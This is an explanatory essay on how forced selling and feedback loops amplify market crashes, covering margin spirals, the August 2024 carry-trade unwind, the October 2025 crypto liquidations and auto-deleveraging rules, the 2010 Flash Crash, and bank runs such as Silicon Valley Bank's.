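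Lenders also set limits by requiring margin, the collateral a trader must keep against a leveraged position. They usually ask for more when prices have been swinging. A margin requirement of 20% allows leverage of 5. Suppose the lender raises it to 25% after the 2% fall. The fund's equity of 18 now supports only 72 of assets, so it must sell 26 instead of 8, and the price falls a further 2.6%. This fall is larger than the original shock and may lead the lender to raise the requirement again. Economists call this a margin spiral. If the fund neither sells nor finds more cash, the lender closes the position itself, which is called a forced liquidation.

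A rule can cause the same kind of selling even when investors haven't borrowed. In the 1980s, American pension funds and other large investors tried to limit their losses with a strategy called portfolio insurance. They followed a computer model and sold more stock-index futures the further shares fell. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day, and a presidential task force partly blamed this mechanical selling. Each investor's plan depended on there being enough buyers, which was reasonable to expect only if few others had the same plan. But shares also fell steeply in countries where hardly anyone used portfolio insurance, so it can't have been the whole cause.

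### August 2024

Modern markets contain many leveraged investors, and a small piece of news can make them all sell. *The market turbulence and carry trade unwind of August 2024* (Aquilina, Lombardi and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, describes an example. The Bank of Japan had just raised interest rates, and on Friday 2 August the United States published somewhat disappointing employment figures. The S&P 500 index of American shares fell 1.8%. On Monday the TOPIX, a broad index of Japanese shares, fell 12%.

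Many of the investors in difficulty had made carry trades, which means borrowing in a currency with low interest rates, such as the yen, to invest in one with higher rates. This earns small, steady profits until the yen rises and makes the debt more expensive. Traders who exit must buy yen to repay their loans, which pushes the yen up further. Aquilina and colleagues put the size of the trade at very roughly ¥40 trillion ($250 billion), but measures ranged from about $14 billion for futures contracts alone to about $500 billion for the broadest measure of yen lending.

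At the same time, the Japan Securities Clearing Corporation, which stands between buyers and sellers of Japanese futures, raised the margin by 60–80% on bets that share indices would rise. A trader with only the minimum margin and no spare cash would have had to cut their position by 38–44%, even if they had lost nothing.

It's harder to say how much of Monday's fall came from forced selling, because the data don't distinguish people who had to sell from people who were alarmed. Aquilina and colleagues infer that leverage amplified the fall, because the news was too minor to explain the reaction and investors seem to have sold unrelated assets to meet margin calls. Bitcoin and Ether, the two largest cryptocurrencies, lost up to 20%. By Friday the S&P 500 had recovered its losses since Monday and the TOPIX most of its own, without any help from the authorities. This suggests that much of the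 selling had little to do with the companies' long-term value, but it doesn't show that the selling was forced, since alarmed investors could also have changed their minds within the week.

The VIX index measures how much investors expect American shares to swing over the next month, and many people use it to decide how much risk to take. Before the US market opened on 5 August, it rose by 180% to almost 66, a level it had reached only in the crises of 2008 and 2020. Todorov and Vilkov (2024), in *Anatomy of the VIX spike in August 2024*, attribute much of the spike to the way dealers quoted prices.

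The VIX comes from the prices of options on the S&P 500. For each option, the calculation uses the midpoint between dealers' buying and selling prices, even if nobody trades. If a dealer offers to buy an option for 5 cents and sell it for 15, the midpoint is 10. If investors become nervous, the dealer may raise these prices to 10 and 30 to avoid selling too many, which doubles the midpoint to 20 although nobody has paid that. Options that pay out only after a steep fall in shares are cheap, seldom traded and heavily weighted in the VIX, and they accounted for about 86% of the spike. When regular trading began, the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed, and the VIX ended the day at around 39.

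A gauge like the VIX can become part of the feedback loop. If cautious dealers widen their quotes and push up the VIX, and lenders raise margins in response, investors have to sell. Todorov and Vilkov warn that spikes in the VIX can spread through margins in this way, but they do not trace any particular sale to this one. The spike can't have caused the 12% fall in Japan, because Tokyo had closed before the VIX's early session started that morning.

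Other automatic trading probably reduced the amplification. Dealers hedge their options positions by trading the underlying shares, and the positions they held on 5 August normally require them to buy when the market falls and sell when it rises.

### The crypto crash of October 2025

In August 2024, many of the rules that forced investors to sell were in private contracts with their lenders, whereas crypto exchanges publish theirs. Most trading on these exchanges is in perpetual futures, which are bets on a coin's price with no expiry date. Traders with long positions gain when the price rises, those with short positions gain when it falls, and every long position has a matching short one. Some exchanges allow leverage of up to 125 times.

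*Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2026) gives the example of a trader who puts up $1,000 of collateral for a $10,000 long position. A 10% fall in the price would use up the collateral, so the exchange's liquidation engine, a program that monitors every account, starts selling the position when the price has fallen by 9%. If it sells at 9% to 10% below the starting price, the collateral covers the loss. But if the price has dropped by 12% before the sale, the loss is $1,200 and the account is $200 short. The exchange then covers the shortfall from an insurance fund, which it builds up from fees.

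On 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened China with a 100% tariff, and crypto prices fell. The data firm Amberdata counted $0.92 billion of liquidations in the nearly eight hours up to 20:50 UTC, then $6.93 billion in the next 40 minutes, including $3.21 billion in a single minute. Amberdata dates the tariff announcement to 14:57 and wonders why the crash came nearly six hours later. The most likely reason is that Trump made the threat in two steps. He spoke of a large tariff increase in the morning, Washington time, and named the 100% figure only in the late afternoon, at about the time the crash began.

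Most buy orders disappeared just as the engines had the most to sell. Across seven large exchanges, orders to buy Bitcoin futures within 0.5% of the current price fell from about $54 million at the start of the day to $0.17 million at 21:27. According to *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026), the effective number of traders supplying liquidity for an average token fell from 8.7 at 18:00 to 2.8 at 21:00. This raises m in the formula for the gain. Some of these market makers (firms that continually offer to buy and sell) had software that stopped quoting, while others may have had staff who switched it off, and the records don't show which happened in each case.

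A pricing rule made things worse on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. Traders there could use USDe, a coin meant to be worth one dollar, as collateral. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) reports that USDe fell to around 65 cents on Binance while staying much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance's software valued collateral at the exchange's own price, so thousands of accounts suddenly had too little and were automatically liquidated. Using an average price from several exchanges would have spared many of them. CoinGecko reports that the chief executive of OKX blamed Binance's marketing for the disaster, but as a competitor he had an obvious interest in doing so.

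### How much of the crash was feedback

Hyperliquid, a smaller exchange, records every trade on a public blockchain, so the sales made by its liquidation engine can be identified. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, used these records to measure the loop gain, which is the fall in price caused by each dollar of forced sales multiplied by the dollars of forced sales that a further fall in price would trigger. The gain was 0.03 on the day before the crash, about 0.2 in its first half-hour, and 0.14 in the next 50 minutes. At a gain of 0.2, feedback increases the original shock by only 25%.

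One reason this figure is so low is that most of Hyperliquid's forced sales never reached the market. The exchange's backstop, a pool of depositors' money that takes over failing positions, absorbed 63% of these sales. In the worst minute, the exchange closed $641 million of long positions but sold only $64 million of that to ordinary buyers.

Garcia Seuma checked the estimate by dividing the $733 million of forced sales that reached the market over the whole crash by the $644 million that did so in the first half-hour, which gives an amplification of 1.14. This probably understates the feedback, because it counts every sale in the first half-hour as part of the original shock, when many must have resulted from earlier sales. A larger problem, which Garcia Seuma acknowledges, is that a coin has roughly the same price on every exchange. If forced sales on Binance lowered the price on Hyperliquid,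 this counts as an outside shock in the calculation. Amplification across the whole market could have been much higher, and nobody appears to have measured it.

The formula has also forecast amplification poorly. Garcia Seuma calculated the gain before 157 episodes in the Bitcoin market and checked whether a higher gain led to more amplification, as 1/(1 − g) implies. It did not, and the test would almost certainly have detected the effect had it existed. One likely explanation is that buyers withdraw only once the crash has begun, so a measurement taken beforehand misses the rise in m.

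It's also hard to tell how much of the selling was voluntary. During the 40 minutes of the crash, the total value of open positions in Amberdata's figures fell by $19.2 billion, while recorded liquidations came to $6.9 billion. The remaining $12.3 billion includes positions that traders chose to close, the fall in value of positions that stayed open, and any liquidations that the exchanges didn't report. Amberdata describes the whole collapse as mechanical, but its data aren't enough to show that.

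### Auto-deleveraging

If the liquidation engine cannot find buyers and the insurance fund runs out, an exchange owes its winning traders more than it can collect from the losing ones. On 10 October this happened on several exchanges at once. They turned to auto-deleveraging, in which the exchange closes winning traders' positions to cancel out the positions of losers who can't pay. BitMEX, an early crypto exchange, introduced the usual algorithm in 2016, and Chitra estimates that exchanges using it handle well over 95% of trading in perpetual futures. It works as follows:

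1. Add up the losing positions that the exchange cannot sell at an acceptable price.
2. Rank the traders on the winning side by their percentage profit multiplied by their leverage.
3. Close the position at the top of the list, then the next one, until the closed positions match the losing ones.

The exchange closes the winning traders' positions at a price it sets to stay solvent. These traders keep their collateral and their profit at that price, but lose any further profit the positions would have made.

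Auto-deleveraging reduces the feedback because it removes a losing position without selling anything on the market, but it hurts people who had done nothing wrong. Many of the short positions that exchanges closed on 10 October were hedges, held by people who also owned coins and wanted protection against a fall. FTI Consulting points out that closing the short side of such a portfolio leaves its owner fully exposed in the middle of a crash. If the owner then sold the coins to limit the damage, this would restore some of the selling that auto-deleveraging had prevented.

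Another complaint is that the ranking can treat similar traders very differently. In one of Chitra's examples, three winning traders have profits of 8, 4 and 0.5, and the exchange needs 7.5 to cover part of its losses. The trader with a profit of 4 happens to rank highest.

| Profit before | Left under the ranking | Left if everyone loses the same percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.6 |
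| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Chitra published his analysis in December 2025 and revised it two months later. His main theorem is that, as an exchange grows, no fixed rule can at once keep uncovered losses rare, leave the biggest winner a decent profit relative to the losses that winners cover, and preserve the exchange's income. Taking a lot from winners keeps the exchange solvent but drives away the customers who pay the most fees, while taking little leaves it short of money. A bigger insurance fund could avoid both problems, but the exchange has to fund it from its own revenue.

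The proof depends on total losses growing faster than the largest single profit. If an exchange has a hundred times as many traders, the losses it must cover also grow about a hundredfold, but the largest profit might grow only tenfold. The biggest winner's remaining profit therefore shrinks towards zero as a share of the losses covered, unless the exchange covers an ever smaller part of them. This is a questionable measure of fairness, since the share would shrink even if the rule took nothing from the biggest winner. The theorem also applies only if losses regularly exceed what the exchange can afford to pay into its insurance fund. Chitra thinks this is true of the large exchanges, but it might not be if they offered less leverage, and then all the goals could be compatible.

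Chitra applies the model to Hyperliquid's records and estimates that the exchange took between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more profit from winners than it needed to. Part of the problem was that it repeatedly used auto-deleveraging, which exchanges had designed as a last resort to use once. Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues (2026), in *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning*, count 16 rounds in about 12 minutes. They propose algorithms that adjust how much to take from winners after each round, and in a replay of the crash the best one reduced the excess to about $3 million. The replay keeps prices and liquidations as they were, so it leaves out how traders would have reacted to a different rule.

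In *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging*, Campbell, Hey and colleagues (2026) at Columbia University dispute the idea that auto-deleveraging confiscates profits. They note that exchanges close positions, and a trader whose position closes at a fair price loses no money at that moment. They cite an analysis of Hyperliquid's records which found that the exchange closed many short positions near the lowest prices of the crash, when their owners would have wanted to take their profits. In the revised version of the paper, Chitra accepts the distinction between closing positions and taking money but keeps the theorem. The two sides are partly answering different questions, and traders' results varied a good deal depending on the round in which the exchange closed their positions.

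Campbell and colleagues ask which positions an exchange should close to be safest against the next price move. When there is only one asset and each position has its own collateral, the exchange should reduce the highest leverage first. Suppose three winning traders each have equity of 1 and positions of 10, 6 and 2, and the exchange must remove 6. It cuts the largest position from 10 to 6, then cuts both positions of 6 to 5, and leaves the smallest alone. Traders can't get better treatment under this rule by splitting an account in two. The rule becomes more complicated when traders hold several coins against the same collateral, because a well-hedged portfolio may not be dangerous even at high leverage.

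Schlegel and Mamageishvili (2026) show in *Path-Independent Deleveraging Rules* that a range of rules lies between these proposals. Cutting everyone's position by the same percentage is the most equal, and cutting the highest leverage first leaves the exchange with the least risk. Between these two extremes, more equal rules leave the exchange with more risk. But when the researchers replayed the October crash in 18 of Hyperliquid's markets, they found that a range of intermediate rules would have been both more equal and less risky than what the exchange did.

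### Counting the damage

Estimates of the liquidations differ by billions of dollars. The most common figure, $19.1 billion in 24 hours across 1.62 million accounts, comes from the data firm CoinGlass (ChainCatcher, *The total liquidation across the network in the past 24 hours*, 2025). Amberdata found $9.9 billion in 14 hours. CoinGlass's longer period explains only part of the $9.2 billion gap. Even if liquidations had continued through the ten extra hours at the $0.37 billion an hour that Amberdata recorded just after the crash, they would have added less than $4 billion.

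The rest probably comes from which exchanges each firm covers and how it fills in missing data. The Block's *Hyperliquid founder criticizes CEXs for underreporting liquidation data after market wipeout* (2025) quotes Jeff Yan, Hyperliquid's co-founder, as saying that Binance publishes at most one liquidation per second even if thousands occur. Yan runs a competitor, but he was citing Binance's own documentation. *Where does the criticality live?* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) reports that Binance has also stopped offering its historical files of individual liquidations. CoinGlass later suggested that the real total was $30–40 billion, according to Bitcoinist's *Here's How Much Was Liquidated In The Crypto Market In 2025*. Totals can also be too high. Hyperliquid's records mark both sides of each forced trade as a liquidation, so counting every marked entry doubles the total.

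These figures all measure the size of the positions, not how much money traders lost. In Chitra's example, the trader who loses $1,000 of collateral adds $10,000 to the count.

Wright, in *October's crash shows crypto has come of age*, argues that the market broadly passed a stress test because it absorbed a record liquidation without the kind of systemic breakdown seen in 2022. Wright works for LMAX Group, which runs trading venues, but the point is fair, since no major exchange failed. Bitcoin fell by at most 15% during the day. Smaller coins fell much further, several by more than 60% at their lowest. The exchanges also stayed solvent partly by closing the positions of customers who could pay their debts, and a stock-market investor would be unlikely to call that a pass. Two months later, the total value of open positions was still more than 40% below its October peak.

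### Funds that have to trade with the trend

Ordinary investors can now buy a fund much like the one in the first example, called a leveraged exchange-traded fund, which promises a multiple of an index's daily return. With $100 of its investors' money, a fund that promises double the return holds $200 of shares. If the index falls by 5%, it has $190 of shares and $90 of equity, so it must sell $10 of shares to hold twice its equity again. A fund that promises the opposite of the index's return also has to sell. It starts with a $100 bet against the index, and after the same fall it has $105 of equity and a $95 bet, so it sells another $10. Both funds also buy after a rise, so their trades add up instead of cancelling out.

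Funds of this kind that track the VIX contributed to its record one-day jump in February 2018. Todorov and Vilkov looked for the same effect in the VIX's August 2024 jump and concluded that the funds were not a main cause, because they held smaller positions by then.

Technology shares sold off in the autumn of 2026, and leveraged funds that held them would have had to sell as prices fell. Nobody seems to have measured this selling as Garcia Seuma did for Hyperliquid, and public stock-market data don't show who sold. As a rough estimate, funds that promise double the daily return and hold $10 billion of investors' money would have to sell about $1 billion of shares after a 5% fall. To tell whether that moved prices, a researcher would also need to know the trading volume at the time and roughly how many other traders expected the sales and either stepped in to buy or sold before the funds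 did.

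## How trading algorithms emptied the market in the 2010 Flash Crash

In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest and closed down 348. The feedback that deepened the fall came mainly from trading volume and the withdrawal of buyers, and much less from borrowers who had to sell.

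Most of the detail comes from two investigations. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate American share and futures trading, published a joint report in September 2010. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces most of its summary. *The Flash Crash*, a study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses the audit trail, a confidential record that identifies the accounts on both sides of every trade. The investigations aren't independent, because the regulators relied partly on an early version of the study, and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC.

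### Minute by minute

The crash started in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index. At $50 per index point, one contract was worth about $55,000. A fund that owns shares can protect itself against a fall in prices by selling E-minis instead of the shares.

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual-fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion. The price is 1,127.75. |
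| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them. The price falls by about 3%. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls by another 1.7%. |
| 2:45:28 | With the price at 1,056, the exchange pauses trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes at 1,056.75. |
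| 2:45:38 | The price starts to climb rapidly. |
| About 2:51 | The fund company's program finishes. |
| 3:06 | The price reaches 1,123.75, almost where it was at 2:32. |

### A program that followed volume

The fund company's program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly that would complete the order. Selling a fixed share of volume is often sensible, because a busy market usually has more buyers. But volume includes every resale of the same contract, so a contract that passes through ten firms in a minute adds ten to the volume, though at most one of those firms keeps it.

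High-frequency traders use software that buys and sells within fractions of a second and rarely keeps what it buys. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts in the E-mini, which made about a third of all trades on the preceding days. On 6 May their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts. When they couldn't find buyers who wanted to keep the contracts, they sold them to one another, which the regulators called a "hot potato" effect.

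Suppose other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and investors buy and hold 900 of the program's contracts each minute. In the first minute, the program sells 9% of 10,000, or 900. Each of those contracts changes hands ten times within the minute, which adds 9,000 to the volume, so in the second minute the program sells 9% of 19,000, or 1,710.

| Minute | Program sells | Total volume | Bought to keep | Left with fast traders |
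|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 19,000 | 900 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,710 | 27,100 | 900 | 810 |
| 3 | 2,439 | 34,390 | 900 | 2,349 |
| 4 | 3,095 | 40,951 | 900 | 4,544 |

Volume has quadrupled, but investors are buying no more than before. By the fourth minute, the fast traders hold more than they held at any point on 6 May, so they would have started to sell too.

The loop gain in this example is 0.09 multiplied by the number of times each contract changes hands. If each contract changed hands only once, the program's sales would level off at just under 1,000 a minute. At ten times, the gain is 0.9 and sales approach 9,000 a minute. At a little over eleven times, the gain reaches 1 and sales would keep growing until the order ran out.

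The feedback loop that afternoon is much harder to measure. According to the regulators' report, the program sold faster as volume rose, but volume was also rising because other investors were selling. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their holdings sold over 80,000 contracts net, including about 35,000 sold by the program, while investors adding to their holdings bought about 50,000. Without the program, buyers and sellers would have been roughly in balance, although fewer buyers would have come if the price hadn't fallen.

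Most of the remaining 30,000 contracts went to traders who bought E-minis and simultaneously sold shares or index funds to profit from small price differences between the two markets. This helped the futures market but spread the fall in prices to the stock market.

### Why the market makers withdrew

A market maker might offer to buy a share at $20.00 and sell it at $20.02, and earn two cents when it does both. This lets other people trade immediately, without waiting for someone who wants the opposite trade. But if the price falls by 20 cents before the firm can resell, it loses as much as it earns from ten successful trades of the same size. The firm can therefore afford to buy only a limited number of shares in a falling market.

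Many of these firms' systems stop automatically when prices move past a set limit, so that staff can check what is happening. At about 2:45, the fall in the E-mini and the main S&P 500 index fund triggered these stops at many firms at once. Staff then had to decide whether to restart the systems. They told regulators they had worried about faulty data, their losses and risk limits, and whether their computers could handle the volume. Some feared a "cataclysmic event" they had not heard about yet.

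Market makers also worried that the exchanges would cancel some trades, and nobody knew during the crash what the cutoff would be. Cancellations can ruin a firm that did nothing foolish. Suppose a share was at $40 at 2:40 p.m. and then fell, and a market maker bought 1,000 shares at $15 and resold them at $20. That evening the exchanges cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from the 2:40 price, which would cancel the firm's purchase but not its sale. The firm would then owe 1,000 shares and have to buy them back at around $40, for a loss of about $20,000.

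Some market makers widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, some offered to trade less, and a significant number left the market. Others went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold, so they could keep up with only some of the shares they usually traded. Firms that normally fill small investors' orders themselves began sending most of those orders to the exchanges, where hardly anyone was left to trade with.

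In some shares the only remaining quotes were stub quotes. Market makers posted these to meet their duty to quote prices at all times, and set them so far from the market that they never expected anyone to trade at them. Automatic orders to sell at any available price were filled at these quotes, and some shares sold for a penny. Some buyers paid $100,000 a share. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at least 60% away from the earlier price. However, over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price.

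Each firm's decision to stop trading was prudent. If one market maker withdraws, the others can usually take over its business. In the Flash Crash, however, so many had similar safeguards based on the same prices that they withdrew together.

### The five-second pause

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, has a safeguard that pauses trading if the next trade would move the price too far. For the E-mini, the limit was six index points. The safeguard is meant to interrupt cascades of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. In the last second before the pause, a run of orders took the price from 1,062 to 1,056, and the next trade would have lowered it by another 6.5 points.

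During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but nobody could trade. The exchange then reopened with an auction, as it does every morning. This let new buy orders accumulate instead of being matched one at a time with the waiting sell orders. Selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared, and the price was rising within ten seconds of the start of the pause.

The five-second pause probably had little effect on the fund company's program, which measured volume over a full minute. After the pause, the program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in under six minutes. It sold about 7,000 a minute, compared with about 2,600 a minute before the pause, yet the price rose. The speed of the selling therefore can't explain the crash without the shortage of buyers.

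This one recovery is weak evidence that pauses work in general, because the E-mini had just fallen 6% for no obvious reason and buyers might have returned within a minute anyway. The recovery also came too late for many individual shares, which had no such pause and were reaching their worst prices as the E-mini rose. The market-wide circuit breakers never triggered. Within weeks, the SEC approved five-minute pauses for any S&P 500 share that moved 10% in five minutes.

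### Did fast traders make it worse?

Kirilenko and colleagues revised their study for years, and their conclusion seems to have changed. *The Flash Crash*, in its December 2010 version (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2010), concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses "exacerbated market volatility". The May 2011 version kept this conclusion. The version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2017 dropped it and found that high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change as prices fell.

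These findings are compatible, and the 2010 version contains both. The fast traders could follow their usual rules and still do more harm, because the market around them was different.

When buyers at the best price want only 100 more contracts, software that detects this early sells them those 100, and the price drops to the next level slightly sooner. In the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders made 34% of the sales that went straight to a waiting buyer, but 55% of the last such sales before the price dropped. They bought in much the same pattern before the price rose. Kirilenko and colleagues explain in the 2014 version of their paper that in a calm market this speeds up small movements in both directions, which roughly cancel out. When nearly everyone is selling, the movements are mostly downwards and add up. Slower market makers also lose money each time, which gives them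 another reason to leave.

The 2017 test could have missed a moderate change in the traders' behaviour, because it compares their holdings with the price second by second and the fall lasted only 808 seconds. It did detect a change among slower market makers, though. The researchers also say that the test can't show cause, since holdings and prices affect each other.

If the fast traders had kept the 2,000 contracts they sold just before the pause, the price would probably have fallen less. But investors sold 30,000 more contracts than they bought, and firms that never held more than about 4,000 could not have absorbed the difference without changing their whole business. The fast traders may have done more harm to other market makers. Kirilenko and colleagues said in 2014 that they could not estimate this harm because the CFTC had cut off academics' access to the data after the group's first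 results came out.

### The seller and the spoofer

The regulators did not name the fund company, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, which said that it had not intentionally disrupted the markets. The strongest evidence against its program is one of the company's own earlier trades. Within the previous year it had run an E-mini selling program at least as large, using a mixture of manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. Selling more slowly on 6 May would have given buyers far longer to arrive, but the two days differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that it would have avoided the crash.

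Nanex, a market-data company, defended the seller, saying it had only waited for buyers and never placed orders that would trade immediately. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study of the seller's trades, which found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade immediately at whatever price is available.

Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, may also have contributed to the crash. In April 2015 the US Department of Justice charged him with 22 criminal counts (Encyclopedia.pub), including fraud and market manipulation. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can accept. A large false sell order makes the price seem about to fall, so other people's software may sell or stop buying. This could have thinned the market on 6 May, but a conviction for spoofing does not show how much. The fund company's sales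 and the withdrawal of market makers are much better documented.

### How much was fear?

The markets were already nervous before the crash. Investors feared that Greece would default on its debts, and Korsmo (2014) points to rising prices for credit insurance as a sign that they feared a wider collapse in the euro zone. In *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a CFTC commissioner called the markets "skittish all day" and said there was no one culprit. By 2:30 the Dow was down about 2.5%, and the value of waiting offers to buy E-minis had dropped from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. Those offers fell to about $58 million at the bottom of the crash.

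The first part of that decline, over several hours, is the best evidence that human worry mattered. A market with half its usual buyers is more sensitive to a large sale, which strengthens any feedback loop that follows. But some of the buyers were probably programs that reduce their offers to buy whenever prices swing, whether or not anyone is afraid. The fund company may also have decided to hedge because of the news from Europe, though the regulators do not give its reasons.

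The last 15 seconds before the pause were too fast for human fear to play much part. Fast traders passed thousands of contracts to one another while the price fell, and software would do that on any day with enough selling and too few buyers willing to hold what they bought. Fear could have mattered again when the market makers' staff had to decide whether to restart their systems, but they describe caution about bad data and unknown risks, with little sign of panic. The small investors who got the worst prices do not seem to have rushed to sell either. Many of them had placed stop-loss orders earlier, which sold their shares automatically.

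## Bank runs through phones and social media

A bank run is a mass withdrawal in which each person who takes money out gives the others more reason to do the same. It can ruin a bank that could otherwise have paid everyone. Unlike in the fastest part of the Flash Crash, people make the decisions in a bank run, and machines mostly spread the news and transfer the money.

### Why a solvent bank can fail

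Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100, and any of them can withdraw at any time. It has 20 in cash and loans that will bring in 85 if it waits for the borrowers to repay. The bank is solvent, because it has 105 to cover debts of 100. But if it has to sell all the loans at once, buyers will pay only 60, so it will have at most 80. It can therefore pay everyone if few depositors withdraw early, but not if they all do.

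The bank can pay the first 20 of withdrawals from cash without a loss. After that, it has to give up loans worth 85/60, or about 1.42, for every 1 it pays out, so each further 1 withdrawn reduces its surplus by about 0.42. The surplus of 5 covers another 12 of withdrawals, so the bank can pay out 32 in total before the people who stay start to lose money.

| Paid to those who leave | Value of the loans left, if held | Still owed to those who stay | Stayers get back, per 1 owed |
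|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 85 | 80 | 1 |
| 32 | 68 | 68 | 1 |
| 50 | 42.5 | 50 | 0.85 |
| 70 | 14.2 | 30 | 0.47 |
| 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

A depositor can know all this, believe the bank's loans are good, and still be right to withdraw. Suppose that either hardly anyone else withdraws or half of the other depositors do. Those who stay earn 1% interest in the first case and lose 15% in the second. Withdrawing is then the better choice if the chance of the second case is above about 6%.

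The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model of bank runs in 1983. In their model, it makes sense for each depositor to do what they expect the others to do. The same bank can therefore survive if everyone expects the others to stay or fail if everyone expects them to run, and the model doesn't predict which will happen.

History suggests that sound banks usually survive runs. *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) used language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on American banks between 1863 and 1934. Strong banks suffered runs too, especially after bad news about the economy or other banks, but typically only weak ones failed. The same economists' review, *Bank Failures* (2026), adds that most failed banks that had runs were probably insolvent anyway, judging by how little their creditors recovered.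 A run could still destroy a sound bank, as in the example, but such cases may be rare.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), in California, held the deposits of technology start-ups and the funds that invest in them. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to over $211 billion in 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. According to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, the bank had removed its protection against rising rates. It also repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could meet heavy withdrawals, and its managers responded partly by making the tests' assumptions less conservative.

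The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits at American banks up to $250,000. About 94% of SVB's deposits were above the limit and therefore uninsured.

On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it was selling securities and planned to raise $2.25 billion in new capital. The next day depositors withdrew $42 billion. According to JD Supra's summary of the California regulator's report, the previous record was $16.7 billion over ten days, at Washington Mutual in 2008. SVB's managers expected another $100 billion to leave on 10 March, which would have brought the two-day total to about four-fifths of the bank's deposits, but the regulator closed the bank that day.

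In the March 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank, software carried out the transfers. Liberty Street Economics' *Anatomy of the Bank Runs in March 2023* (2024) explains that banks send most large payments through Fedwire, which moves money between their accounts at the Federal Reserve. Software also selected which posts Twitter users saw and which they received as phone notifications. But people made the bank's announcement, wrote the posts, called each other and decided to withdraw. Software agents that move deposits by themselves could make that decision in a future run. The Federal Reserve's review, quoted by NTD, said the run was "fueled by social media" and by the bank's concentrated network of investors. Nobody seems to have measured how many depositors acted on a notification and how many on a call from an investor.

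The largest depositors mattered most in the run on SVB. *Dissecting Depositor Flight*, an FDIC staff study of individual transactions (2026), found that the bank's top depositors held 39% of its deposits. A customer needed $49 million in the bank to count as one of them, Banking Dive reports, while customers whose deposits were fully insured generally didn't run before the failure. The people who ran were therefore typically finance directors with millions to lose, and much less often ordinary customers with a banking app.

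Phones were probably not essential to the run on SVB, since a finance director could have wired the money in 2008 too. Faster payments and news shorten the time between one round of withdrawals and the next. A queue at a branch limits how much money can leave in a day and gives managers an evening to find a lender. SVB lost deposits about 25 times as fast as Washington Mutual had, and it had no workable plan for raising cash quickly.

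### What the Twitter data show

In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much Twitter (now X) contributed to bank runs. They collected about 5.4 million English-language tweets about American banks, posted between January 2020 and 13 March 2023. Each tweet contained a cashtag, a dollar sign followed by a company's stock symbol.

Tweets posted during a run could be a result of it, so the researchers measured each bank's exposure before the run, using tweets about that bank from 1 January to 15 February 2023. Daily deposit figures weren't available, so they used the fall in each bank's share price from 1 to 14 March as a stand-in for the severity of the run.

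In the latest revision, from August 2025, banks with high exposure lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock-market value than other banks. The better-known figure, 6.6 points for the most exposed third of banks, comes from the June 2023 draft. The first draft, from two months earlier, gave about 6 points. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2026, but first author Cookson's teaching page still gives 6.6. The estimate fell by a third between drafts, which suggests that it depends a good deal on how the researchers set up the comparison, though all the versions find a sizeable effect.

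In the hourly data, heavy tweeting about a bank over the previous four hours predicted further falls in its share price during the run, especially if the bank was already vulnerable. This held when the researchers allowed for earlier price falls, which could have prompted the tweets. In the June 2023 draft, vulnerable banks with the most Twitter activity lost 30% of their value between 6 and 14 March, while those with little activity lost 15%.

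The paper's 2023 drafts reported that immediate losses followed negative tweets, especially those by people in the start-up world. The 2025 revision concludes that attention amplifies the risk of a run, particularly when many people retweet, but negative sentiment does not. This fits the theory fairly well, because a depositor deciding whether to run needs to know how many others are looking at the same news, and can see this from a widely shared post even if its tone is calm.

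Banks with more exposure to Twitter also had larger outflows of deposits in the first quarter of 2023. This finding is important because it concerns withdrawals themselves, but quarterly figures can't show whether the tweets or the withdrawals came first.

### Tweets or balance sheets?

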